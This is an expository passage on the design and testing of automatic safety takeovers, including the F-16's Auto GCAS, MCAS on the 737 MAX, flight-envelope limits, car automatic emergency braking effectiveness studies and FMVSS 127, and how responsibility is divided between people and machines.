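The gap between 1.5 and 0.8 seconds makes the takeover acceptable. Aviation Today (2018) explains that a pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would already have pulled up. Unlike CAMA and the Delft assistant, the machine doesn't have to guess the pilot's intentions, because hardly any sensible plan involves still descending that close to the ground.

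The recovery also has to be forceful. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) defines a nuisance-free takeover as "timely and aggressive". A gentle pull-up has to start earlier, and the pilot may see it as needless because a harder pull a moment later would also have worked.

Before it takes over, the F-16 system shows converging arrows on the pilot's head-up display and sounds a warning. This alert comes too late for many pilots to act on, but it signals what is about to happen.

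### Why rescue comes last

The designers ranked three requirements, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* sets out in order:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. *Do not interfere.* Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without the system acting.
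3. *Prevent collisions.*

Ranking the system's purpose last makes sense because a failed rescue matters only in the rare emergency, while a harmful takeover can happen on any flight. Suppose pilots fly into the ground once in a million hours, and a system prevents 98% of those crashes. If it also takes over wrongly once in 100,000 hours, and one in ten of these errors causes a crash, it adds one crash per million hours, which cancels the whole benefit.

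LeClair and colleagues express this balance as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system ÷ risk of collision without it

The numerator includes collisions the system could never have prevented, those it tried and failed to prevent, and those it caused. In the example, the ratio is (0 + 0.02 + 1) ÷ 1 = 1.02, so the system makes flying slightly more dangerous.

Non-interference comes before rescue because pilots may switch off a system that interferes with their flying, and then it can't prevent a crash. But a system that waits until the last half-second to avoid interfering will fail in some cases where an earlier pull-up would have worked.

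Doing no harm is also harder when other aircraft are nearby, because a pull-up that avoids the ground can lead into one of them. AFRL therefore developed a second system to prevent mid-air collisions, in which the computers of two fighters continuously exchange data and coordinate their flight paths. The system can choose from nine manoeuvres. The laboratory then began combining the two systems so that avoiding one kind of collision would not cause the other.

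### Counting the saves

Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. The testers also checked for needless takeovers. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* quotes an engineer who flew on many of the runs and saw the aircraft kick up dirt from the desert floor without triggering the system.

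Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the highest published count. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, but a 2021 source reported 11 pilots, so both are probably from that year or later. The Air Force had expected the system to save 10 pilots over the F-16's remaining service life.

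Somebody has to reconstruct what happened to establish that the machine saved the pilot. In one case, a student pilot fainted in a turn at more than 8 g, and his jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor was watching from another aircraft and calling on him to recover when the jet rolled upright and climbed. The instructor could not tell whether the student had woken up or the machine had taken control. They found out after the flight from the recording of the head-up display.

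The recording shows that the system acted, but not what would have happened otherwise. That is easy to judge when the pilot was unconscious, but harder in the first save, in which the pilot joined in, pulled 7 g and levelled out about 1,300 feet higher than the machine alone would have done. He may have been about to pull up anyway. However, Auto GCAS acts so late that a pilot who has not yet acted has very little chance of doing so in time, so its saves are more convincing than those of a system that intervenes early. The published counts do not include a formal criterion for a save.

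### The version for light aircraft

NASA adapted the same idea for small aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) report that the system prevented 98.45% of crashes in more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. They also ran it on recorded tracks of ordinary Cessna 172 flights near Van Nuys airport in California. It would have taken over on 34% of 8,241 flight segments, and about twice per flight hour overall.

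The activations happened in a replay, so nobody was on board a Cessna that pulled up by itself. The system had good reason to act in some cases, when pilots were practising emergency landings away from a runway. A few activations came from faulty altitude data. But most happened near runways, often during touch-and-go landings, in which a pilot lands and takes off again without stopping.

The system was meant to stay silent near runways, so it ignored terrain threats inside a rectangle around each known runway. In one month's data, this reduced the share of flights with an activation from 60% to 34%. Many of the remaining activations came just outside the rectangle, as the aircraft lined up to land.

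The fighter and the Cessna differ in several ways that affect how often a takeover is needless.

| | F-16 | Light aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the recovery | 5 g | Usually under 2 g with a certified autopilot |
| Escape manoeuvres | Straight pull-up | Climb to the left, straight ahead or to the right |
| Reaction time left at takeover | 0.25–0.8 s | 4–10 s considered acceptable |
| Typical flying near the ground | Attack runs and low-level missions | Landings and landing practice |

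The system for light aircraft picks whichever of the three escape manoeuvres stays available longest, so it can wait longer than a system with only one. The margin of 4 to 10 seconds comes from LeClair and colleagues, who had an unaware and disoriented civilian pilot in mind. Such a pilot may need help that early, but a competent pilot approaching a landing will often be within the same margin. A fighter pilot lowers the landing gear before landing, and the machine can take this as a sign that the descent is deliberate. Most Cessna 172s have fixed gear, so the machine has to infer a landing from position alone.

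Most activations in the simulations left a comfortable distance between the aircraft and the ground, so the system could probably act later and still succeed. LeClair and colleagues flew a different version of the software on 53 flights and found few needless takeovers. But their target for cruising flight over mountains is one needless takeover per 1,000 hours, and 61 hours of flying are far too few to show that a system meets it.

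Their proposed limits for dangerous errors also depend on the pilot. They would allow one false takeover that creates a risk of collision per 10,000 hours near airports and one per 100,000 hours elsewhere. American light aircraft have about one fatal accident of any kind per 100,000 hours, so the limits are safe only if pilots can stop nearly all false takeovers before they end in a crash.

### MCAS

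Pilots on two Boeing 737 MAX flights could not take back control from MCAS, an automated system that repeatedly pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong with the aircraft's flight path. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the airflow. MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, compensated by turning the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It acted on the angle of attack and, unlike Auto GCAS, did not predict a path or check whether the aircraft was near the ground.

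The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor it was using read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's accident investigators, the captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times with the trim switch on his control column, and MCAS kept pushing it down again. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

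The system's authority had grown during development. At first, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees and activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. Boeing then extended it to slower flight, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. A single sensor could now trigger a much stronger action, and two activations in a row could move the stabiliser to the end of its range. The US transportation department's inspector general found in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change.

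Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It assumed that crews would treat a fault as a *runaway stabiliser*, a known emergency in which the stabiliser moves by itself, and would respond within seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, found that Boeing's tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. On the real flights, the crews also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

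The crews could stop MCAS with a pair of switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser. The day before the Lion Air crash, pilots who met the same fault on the same aircraft had used them and finished their flight. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Investigators disagree on how much the crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report attributes the crash to MCAS, while the NTSB objected that the report covers too little of the crew's actions, including leaving the engines at high thrust.

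The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 after Boeing had changed each of these features.

| | At the time of the crashes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two, and MCAS stays off if they disagree |
| Repetition | Again after each correction by the pilot | Once for each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
| Authority | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Never more than the pilot can counter by pulling the column |
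| Crew knowledge | No explanation in the manual | Explanation and simulator training |

LeClair and colleagues conclude from the MAX that designers must show that a safety system prevents accidents and also look for safe situations in which it could cause one. For MCAS, that would have meant examining the effects of a false activation. Soon after takeoff, a false activation of MCAS points the aircraft at the ground, whereas a false pull-up by Auto GCAS usually takes it away from the ground. MCAS therefore needed stronger evidence than Auto GCAS before acting, but it had less.

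MCAS reset after each pilot correction and could then activate again, even though a pilot reversing its action 20 times is evidence that the system is wrong. A machine takeover should become harder to trigger after a human override, unless there is independent evidence that the person is confused. Boeing also expanded the system's authority without reconsidering its earlier decision to rely on one sensor. Expanding what a machine may do is a reason to redo its safety analysis from the beginning.

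### Limits a person can and cannot exceed

Many modern airliners keep the pilot within a *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and forces that the aircraft can safely withstand. Airbus and Boeing do this differently.

An Airbus has hard limits when its computers are working normally. It will not bank beyond 67 degrees or, with the flaps up, pull more than 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. The Boeing 777 uses soft limits instead. Its control wheel pushes back beyond 35 degrees of bank, but the pilot can go further by pushing harder.

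A hard limit lets a frightened pilot pull back fully and get the most performance the aircraft can safely deliver, without judging where the limit is. A soft limit lets the pilot exceed it in an emergency the designers did not foresee, such as a choice between overstressing the aircraft and hitting a mountain. It also lets the pilot override the computer when the computer is wrong.

Hard limits can be wrong too. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 over the Indian Ocean suddenly pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators traced this to false angle-of-attack data from one of the aircraft's three sensor units and to a flaw in how the flight computers filtered that data. Because of the flaw, having two other units did not help.

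A limit should therefore be hard only where there is almost never a good reason to exceed it and the machine can measure it very reliably. The condition for a hard stop on a prescription is similar, but a pilot, unlike a prescriber, has no time to call someone when the system blocks an action.

Auto GCAS is soft in this sense, because the pilot can pull harder than the machine does or disable it. The system that prevents collisions between fighters is harder in one respect, because one of its nine manoeuvres locks the controls until the danger has passed. Locking them makes sense when the other aircraft's escape depends on this one holding its course.

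A car's steering assistance must be weak enough for the driver to overcome by strength alone. Regulation 171 limits the steering effort needed to override it to 50 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a 5 kg weight. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 cm, this is a torque of 9.5 newton metres, about three times the resistance in the earlier example of a driver holding the wheel 15 degrees from the machine's target.

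The regulation sets a maximum for this effort but no minimum. If very little force is enough to override the system, a driver who flinches or slumps against the wheel can cancel a useful action by accident. Designers can reduce that risk by having the system check whether the driver is looking at the road, or whether the force lasts longer than a twitch.

What a system does after a human overrides it matters as much as the force needed to override it. If a driver brakes harder than the system, UNECE rules forbid the assistance to resume until the driver takes a separate action. If the driver presses the accelerator instead, the assistance resumes by itself afterwards. The difference is sensible, because a driver who brakes has often seen something the car has missed. MCAS required no such action and started again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch.

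### Giving control back

A person who gets control back needs to know that the machine had it, that the machine has now released it, and what state the vehicle is in. A 5 g pull-up needs little announcement, but a gentler takeover can go unnoticed, as happened with the helicopter pilot whose assistant completed his checklist.

LeClair and colleagues recommend a silent warning light just before a takeover, because a sound would annoy pilots who are about to act anyway. Once the machine acts, a visual warning and a voice should both alert the pilot, and the voice should also tell the pilot to adjust engine power if the machine can't. If the pilot disconnects the system during the manoeuvre, the visual warning should stay on as long as the ground is a threat. Otherwise, a pilot who mistakenly cancels a correct takeover would lose both the protection and the warning.

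It is less clear how much explanation people can use. In *Designing a Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues had 24 people drive a simulated car that braked and steered itself to avoid a police car. Half heard a beep, and half heard a voice explain that the car had intervened to prevent an accident. The drivers rated their workload at 39 out of 100 with the beep and 38 with the voice, so the explanation did not noticeably add to it. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

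The machine also has to choose what the vehicle will be doing when the human regains control. LeClair and colleagues compare four ways to end a recovery in a light aircraft.

| When the ground is no longer a threat | Advantage or danger | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Keep climbing on the current heading | Leads away from the ground, in roughly the direction the pilot wanted | Yes |
| Disconnect the autopilot | Suits low-level missions, but a confused pilot may descend again | For some missions |
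| Fly level | May lead straight back towards the same hill | No |
| Continue the last manoeuvre | May turn past the safe heading and towards other terrain | No |

The last option can go wrong. For example, the machine may begin a 180-degree turn and be clear of the hill after 45 degrees. If it keeps turning, the pilot takes over at some arbitrary point, perhaps in cloud and facing another slope.

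The F-16's system disconnects as soon as the aircraft is on a safe path. That suits a pilot who was briefly distracted and wants to continue the mission, but not one who has fainted. Altunkaya and Ozkol cite research that puts total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds, much longer than a pull-up takes. If the pilot is still unconscious when the system disconnects, the protection is that the same system can pull the aircraft up again if it starts to descend.

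Cars have a similar problem when the assistance reaches its limits, for instance in a sharp bend. If nobody is steering and the car starts to cross a lane marking, Regulation 171 requires it to keep steering as far as possible while warning the driver, without suddenly withdrawing support. The regulation also suggests that the car should not stop steering while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The car gives up control when the driver takes it, and stops itself if nobody does.

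An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a light aircraft that keeps climbing on one heading eventually runs out of fuel or reaches its maximum altitude. Some light aircraft have an emergency system that can find an airport and land without the pilot. A ground-collision system could pass control to this emergency system if the pilot had neither touched the controls nor answered a prompt within, say, a minute of the recovery. By then, the aircraft would be well clear of the ground, and a pilot who was slow to respond could still cancel the landing.

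## Testing whether the sequence works

An automatic landing after a ground-collision avoidance recovery gives an unconscious pilot another chance to survive, but it can also fail or activate needlessly. Designers have to measure each step separately, as well as the final outcome, to know whether a step improves safety.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
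| Share of problems resolved at each step | Problems that end at a step, divided by problems that reach it | Some people would have acted without help |
| Nuisance interventions per hour | Needless alerts, blocks and takeovers, each counted separately | A person can be wrong about what was needless |
| Safety margin when the machine acts | Time or distance left before the last safe moment | An average hides the few cases with no margin |
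| Late or failed takeovers | Failures divided by all takeovers that were needed | The machine's log leaves out those it never started |
| Changes in behaviour over months | Response times, alerts per hour, and how many people switch the system off | People who switch it off drop out of the data |

The first measure needs a comparison group. Suppose a collision alert sounds 1,000 times and drivers brake in time in 900 cases. If drivers in 1,000 similar cases without the alert brake in time in 850, the alert resolved 50 problems, not 900. The favourable ratings of the Munich helicopter assistant lack such a comparison, since no crew flew without it.

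A better alert can make the takeover look worse. Suppose 100 problems reach the takeover and it fails in 5. With a better alert, perhaps only 40 reach it, mostly difficult ones, and it fails in 4. Its success rate falls from 95% to 90%, even though accidents drop from 5 to 4.

Takeovers are rare, so it takes a lot of testing to show that they work. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate is below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 takeovers without a failure. The 1,670 automatic recoveries in the F-16 tests put the upper limit at about 1 in 560 for the conditions that the testers flew. Showing that a light aircraft has less than one needless takeover per 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours without any.

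A trial needs to observe drivers for months to detect gradual changes in their behaviour. If a driver gets more alerts per hour in the sixth month than in the first, the driver may be following other cars more closely because the machine has always braked in time.

### Alerts alone and alerts with automatic braking

The largest field comparison of alerts with alerts plus machine takeover comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Carmakers share data with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, through the partnership, and the non-profit MITRE analyses it. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) compares cars with only forward collision warning, and cars with both the warning and automatic braking, to cars with neither. The table shows the reduction in crashes where the car ran into the vehicle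 ahead, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Crashes | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16% (13 to 20%) | 49% (48 to 50%) |
| With any injury | 19% (13 to 25%) | 53% (51 to 54%) |
| With a serious or fatal injury | 21% (−7 to 41%) | 42% (33 to 50%) |

For every 100 crashes among cars with neither a warning nor automatic braking, there would be 84 with the warning alone and 51 with both. Adding automatic braking therefore prevents 33 of those 84 crashes, or 39%.

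This is strong evidence for having a takeover as the last step. It doesn't show how much of the 49% comes from drivers responding to the alert, because every car with automatic braking also had the alert.

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) used equipment records for 98 million vehicles and police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. The two sources had 7.7 million vehicles in common. The overall effect of automatic braking was again 49%, rising from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models. PARTS could not estimate the effect of warnings alone again because too few newer cars had a warning without automatic braking.

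Braking too late to prevent a crash still makes it less severe, so automatic braking should reduce injuries more than crashes. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found this for crashes with moderate or worse injuries, which fell by 55%, but fatal and serious crashes fell by only 42%. PARTS suggests that many of these involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed to handle.

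### How PARTS matches crashes to equipment

Every vehicle has a unique 17-character identification number. Carmakers use it to record what they installed in each car, and police include it in crash reports. MITRE can match the two sets of records to find which cars in a crash had automatic braking when they left the factory.

The number of crashes alone would be misleading, because cars with automatic braking may be driven more or less than others. PARTS usually has no mileage data, so it uses a second type of crash as a stand-in for time spent in traffic. A car's automatic brakes should have little effect on how often another vehicle hits it from behind. The calculation is:

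reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with braking) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without braking)

In *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), PARTS checked this method against odometer readings for two models from each of nine carmakers.

| | With automatic braking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Was struck from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 |
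| Striking ÷ struck | 0.235 | 0.496 |
| Distance driven | 66.8 billion miles | 23.7 billion miles |

The reduction is 53% in the raw counts and 48% after adjustment for model year, state, calendar year and whether the car belonged to a fleet. Using actual mileage instead of struck-from-behind crashes gives an adjusted reduction of 50%, so these crashes are a good stand-in for mileage.

### What could still distort the result

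A careful driver who keeps a long following distance will hit fewer cars but may be struck from behind as often as anyone else. If careful drivers are more likely to buy cars with automatic braking, the method will attribute to the brakes some of the reduction in crashes that is due to the drivers' caution. The main PARTS studies adjust for age, sex, alcohol, weather and other factors, but they have no direct measure of how people drive.

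Almost all of the newest cars have automatic braking, so there are few without it to compare them with. PARTS looked at how crash rates fell between the 2015 and 2019 models among cars without automatic braking, and assumed that this trend continued. If other improvements reduced crash rates faster in later models, the 52% is too high.

The studies also cannot show whether a system was on during the crash. They average good and bad systems together, and PARTS's rules prevent it from publishing results for individual carmakers. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the government pays for the work, but every participant has to agree before the partnership acts. That gives carmakers a say in which questions it studies.

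Other studies have found similar results. Autoblog reports that the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 43% fewer rear-end crashes among pickup trucks with automatic braking. A study by General Motors and the University of Michigan found 57% fewer injury crashes with automatic braking, according to CollisionWeek (2026), though both organisations also take part in PARTS. Confounding could change the estimate by several percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 16% and 49%.

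### Lane warnings and lane keeping

PARTS made a similar comparison for crashes in which a single vehicle leaves the road. Lane-departure warning only alerts the driver. Lane keeping also steers briefly when the car drifts, and lane centring steers continuously.

| Equipment | Reduction in the 2022 study | Reduction in the 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 3% (−2 to 8%) | 2% (−1 to 5%) |
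| Warning and lane keeping | 8% (5 to 12%) | 5% (3 to 8%) |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 9% (4 to 14%) | 4% (1 to 8%) |

The warning alone had no detectable effect, and steering by the machine had a small one. The results for lane systems are less certain than those for braking. In the 2022 study, leaving vehicle model or crash year out of the calculation changed the lane results considerably.

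The effect is probably small partly because drivers switch these systems off. PARTS cites research suggesting that lane systems may be off half the time, while drivers mostly leave automatic braking on. If a system is on in half of all driving and reduces crashes by 5% overall, it reduces them by about 10% while it is on, assuming the drivers who switch it off have the same crash risk as the others. A designer could therefore prevent as many crashes by persuading everyone to leave the system on as by doubling its effectiveness.

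### The cost of false braking

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about sudden, unexplained braking while driver assistance was in use. In 2024, it expanded a separate investigation into unnecessary automatic braking to cover almost three million Hondas. Complaints can reveal a problem but not how common it is, because most drivers who experience false braking never report it. The Tesla complaints, at fewer than one per 1,000 cars, therefore understate how many drivers experienced it.

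Automatic braking does more good than harm only if false braking is very rare. In PARTS's mileage data, cars without automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about 0.22 times per million miles. Halving that rate would prevent 0.11 crashes per million miles. If one false braking event in 50 caused a crash (an invented figure), a false event every 180,000 miles would cancel the benefit. At 12,000 miles a year, that is one every 15 years.

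If false braking caused many crashes, cars with automatic braking would be struck from behind more often. PARTS found that they were struck 6% less often, with a confidence interval of 1 to 10%. A more cautious calculation widened the interval to between 14% less often and 3% more often. This makes a large increase unlikely, but other differences between the cars or their drivers could hide a small one. The figures also leave out frightened drivers and crashes that nobody reported to the police.

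### What FMVSS 127 requires

The American standard FMVSS 127 will require both a warning and automatic braking on new cars and light trucks. NHTSA (2024) sets out the main requirements:

- *Warning.* The car must give a visual signal and a sound when a collision is imminent, and must suppress its own music or other audio so that the driver can hear it.
- *Braking.* The warning and the automatic brakes must work between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian.
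- *Avoiding contact.* In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the target at all.
- *False braking.* The car must pass two tests for needless braking, one over a steel plate in the road and one between two parked cars.
- *Faults.* The car must tell the driver if a malfunction or a blocked sensor prevents the system from meeting the standard.

FMVSS 127 lets carmakers decide when the brakes start and how hard they work, whereas UN Regulation 152 fixes the interval between the warning and emergency braking. Carmakers asked to be allowed several attempts to pass, with a standard such as five successes out of seven, but NHTSA refused. A car that touches the target in only 5% of runs has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without contact, so carmakers need to build in a considerable margin.

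The tests for false braking are much less demanding. They cover two known causes, and a car that brakes needlessly once in 100,000 miles would almost certainly pass both. The standard also forbids a control whose only purpose is to switch automatic braking off. This keeps drivers from losing the protection, but it makes false braking harder for them to prevent, so regulators should also check for false braking in actual traffic.

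As of early December 2026, most carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, and small manufacturers have a year longer. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move these dates to 2031 and 2032. Despite the title, the extension is not final, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. A carmakers' lawsuit against the standard was on hold in April (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

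NHTSA now says that the technology has progressed less than it expected and that 2025 models still have difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024, it defended the original date by pointing to rapid progress. The share of tested vehicles that avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h in every run had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year. Both statements can be true because a daytime test at 70 km/h is easier than the standard's hardest tests. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking, which would help settle how strict the standard should be.

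### Layers of protection in process plants

Chemical plants have long used a sequence of alarm, human response and machine action. If the pressure in a reactor rises too far, an alarm sounds so that the operator can reduce it. If the operator doesn't succeed, an automatic system shuts the process down. A relief valve may provide further protection.

Engineers estimate the risk with *layers of protection analysis*, in which they multiply how often the pressure would rise too far by each layer's probability of failure. They normally assume that even a well-trained operator will fail to deal with an alarm at least one time in ten. They use a rate as low as one in ten only if the alarm is clear, the response is written down and practised, and the operator has enough time, typically ten minutes or more. They can assume that a well-designed and regularly tested automatic shutdown reduces the risk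 by a factor of 100 or more.

Under these rules, a collision warning that leaves a driver two seconds to respond would get no credit. The PARTS result suggests that this is only slightly too strict, because a 16% reduction means the warning alone divides the number of rear-end crashes by about 1.2, not by ten.

Suppose nevertheless that an assistant system's alert fails to get a response 10% of the time and its takeover fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is:

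0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Now suppose that both steps use the same sensor, which misses the hazard once in 200 times. In those cases there is neither an alert nor a takeover:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006, or 1 in 167

The shared sensor now causes five out of six failures. Making the takeover ten times more reliable would improve the overall failure rate only to about 1 in 196, while halving the sensor's faults would improve it to 1 in 286. A designer who tested the alert and the takeover separately, with a working sensor each time, would not find the sensor's effect.

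Plant engineers do not count an alarm and a shutdown as two layers of protection if they depend on the same sensor. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol. The operators' alarms relied on that gauge, so they did not sound. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it wasn't working either. The tank overflowed, and the explosion injured more than 40 people.

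Steps that share no parts can still fail together when the same conditions make the task harder for both human and machine. Suppose that in the worst tenth of conditions, such as fog, drivers miss half of all alerts and takeovers fail 5.5% of the time. In all other conditions, drivers miss 5.6% of alerts and takeovers fail 0.5% of the time. The averages are still about 10% and 1%, but both steps fail together about once in 333 times, rather than the once in 1,000 expected if their failures were independent.

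The PARTS results suggest that this happens on the road. In the 2022 study, automatic braking reduced crashes by 50% on straight roads, but by only 34% on curves and 34% among drivers over 75. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with automatic braking made up an unusually large share of cars in rear-end crashes on curves, on wintry roads and among older drivers. These associations do not prove that the brakes failed, but they are good reasons to test both steps together in difficult conditions instead of multiplying their average failure rates.

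### A test plan

The safest order is to begin where a mistake can't hurt anyone and give the machine more authority only as the evidence improves.

1. *Replay recorded data.* The developers run the software on recordings of ordinary work and of past accidents. They count how often it would have acted needlessly and how much margin would have been left when it did act. If it never acts needlessly in 10,000 hours of varied recordings, the true rate is probably below one in about 3,300 hours. They also feed it faulty sensor data. Replay can't show how people respond, because the people in the recordings never received the alerts.
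2. *Use a simulator.* Typical users face hazards that would be too dangerous to create on a road or in the air. Some get the full sequence, some only the alerts and some no help, so that the developers can see what each step adds. Each person should meet the most important hazard without expecting it, which usually works only once. The tests should include a failed sensor, a needless takeover and a user who doesn't respond.
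3. *Run it silently in the field.* The software records when it would have intervened but does nothing. If the person does nothing either and no harm follows, the intervention was probably needless. If the person acts just before the machine would have, the recording shows how much time was left. Silent operation also reveals unusual situations that the developers did not think to simulate.
4. *Release it in stages.* The developers first switch on the alerts for a small group, and then the takeover. They choose at random who gets each step first, so that careful drivers don't all end up in the same group. They follow everyone for months, including those who switch the system off.

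Some harms appear only after release, like the delayed treatments in the Philadelphia hard-stop trial. Before each stage of a release, developers should therefore set limits on needless takeovers and serious harm, and decide who has the authority to stop the release.

Random assignment would remove most of the confounding in the PARTS studies, but measuring crashes directly requires many cars. At 0.22 rear-end crashes per million miles and 12,000 miles a year, a one-year trial would need about 19,000 cars in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 49% reduction. Detecting a 16% reduction would take about 210,000 cars in each group. A carmaker could run the first trial on a popular model. For smaller improvements, it would have to rely mainly on safety margins and response times, and check later whether crashes also fell.

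Making a takeover stronger can invalidate earlier test results, as it did with MCAS, and so can changing a threshold or sensor. An updated system should therefore go back to the first stage of testing. Replay and simulation take little time once the recordings and scenarios exist.

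## Who is responsible at each step

Even a well-tested assistant system will sometimes fail, and somebody then has to answer for the harm. Escalation makes this hard to settle, because person and machine may have swapped roles several times within seconds. Four things that usually belong to one person can come apart:

- *Ability* is having the skill, information and time to act.
- *Authority* is permission to act, or to decide who acts.
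- *Control* is actual influence over what happens.
- *Responsibility* is a duty to deal with something beforehand, and having to answer for the outcome afterwards.

In a fair design, people have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only where they have both authority and ability. A sleeping driver still has the authority to steer but has lost the ability. Sometimes nobody has control, as when the driver expects the car to brake but the car's designers have left braking to the driver.

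Responsibility for a machine's actions falls on people or organizations because a machine cannot pay damages or learn from punishment, even when it has ability, authority and control. Those responsible may include its makers, its users or the hospital that installed it.

| Step | Who has authority | Who has control | Who should answer for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The person | The person, if there is time to act | The person for the response, the maker for the timing and clarity |
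| Suggestion | The person | The person | The person for accepting it, as far as they could judge it, and the maker for its quality |
| Hard stop | Whoever set the rule or can grant an exception | The machine over the blocked action, the person over the alternatives | The institution for needless delay, the person for the alternative they choose |
| Machine takeover | The machine, usually subject to human override | The machine | The maker for the action, the person for what led to it and for any human override |

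An alert gives the machine no control, but it changes what people can blame the user for. After an alert, a driver who might otherwise say they had not seen the danger seems to have ignored it. A maker can therefore reduce its apparent responsibility by adding an alert, whether or not the alert helps anyone.

A person's responsibility for accepting a suggestion depends partly on how much time they have to judge it. The air traffic controllers at Delft who did not veto a proposal within 15 seconds had not really chosen it. A pilot who follows a TCAS resolution advisory controls the aircraft but has very little authority to refuse, so it would be unfair to blame the pilot for a wrong advisory.

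A hard stop can leave a prescriber responsible for a patient without the authority to order the drug. If no pharmacist answers the phone at night, the hospital should be responsible for the delay.

In a machine takeover, the person usually keeps the authority to cancel, even when unable to use it. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses probability theory to examine when a machine should take authority on its own initiative. If a machine can do this, its designers are responsible for deciding in advance when it should.

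### An alert that comes too late

It seems reasonable to hold people responsible only for what they could have changed. Blaming someone for an unavoidable accident is unfair and gives nobody a reason to behave differently.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s gives its only alert one second before it would hit a stationary car. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, so the crash happens before they can brake. Whether they are responsible therefore depends on what happened before the alert.

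| Before the alert | What the driver could have changed | What the maker could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was reading a message | Could have watched the road | Could have detected the distraction and given an earlier alert |
| The driver was watching, but a bend hid the obstacle | Perhaps the speed | Perhaps the speed the system allowed on that bend |
| The driver had fainted without warning | Nothing | Could have made the car brake by itself |
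| The driver's mind had wandered after an hour of supervising | Could have taken a break | Could have given the driver more to do |

The principle therefore has to cover earlier choices as well as those made in the final second. It also needs a limit, since a driver could avoid every crash by not driving. A reasonable limit is to count only choices that made the harm foreseeably more likely.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a driver's attention drifts. A driver chooses to read a message, but most people lose attention during long monitoring without choosing to, and makers know this. Makers can change the design, while the driver can only try harder. The driver and the maker may each have been able to prevent the accident alone, so finding one at fault doesn't clear the other.

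### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human nearest to a complex automated system often takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls that person's position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

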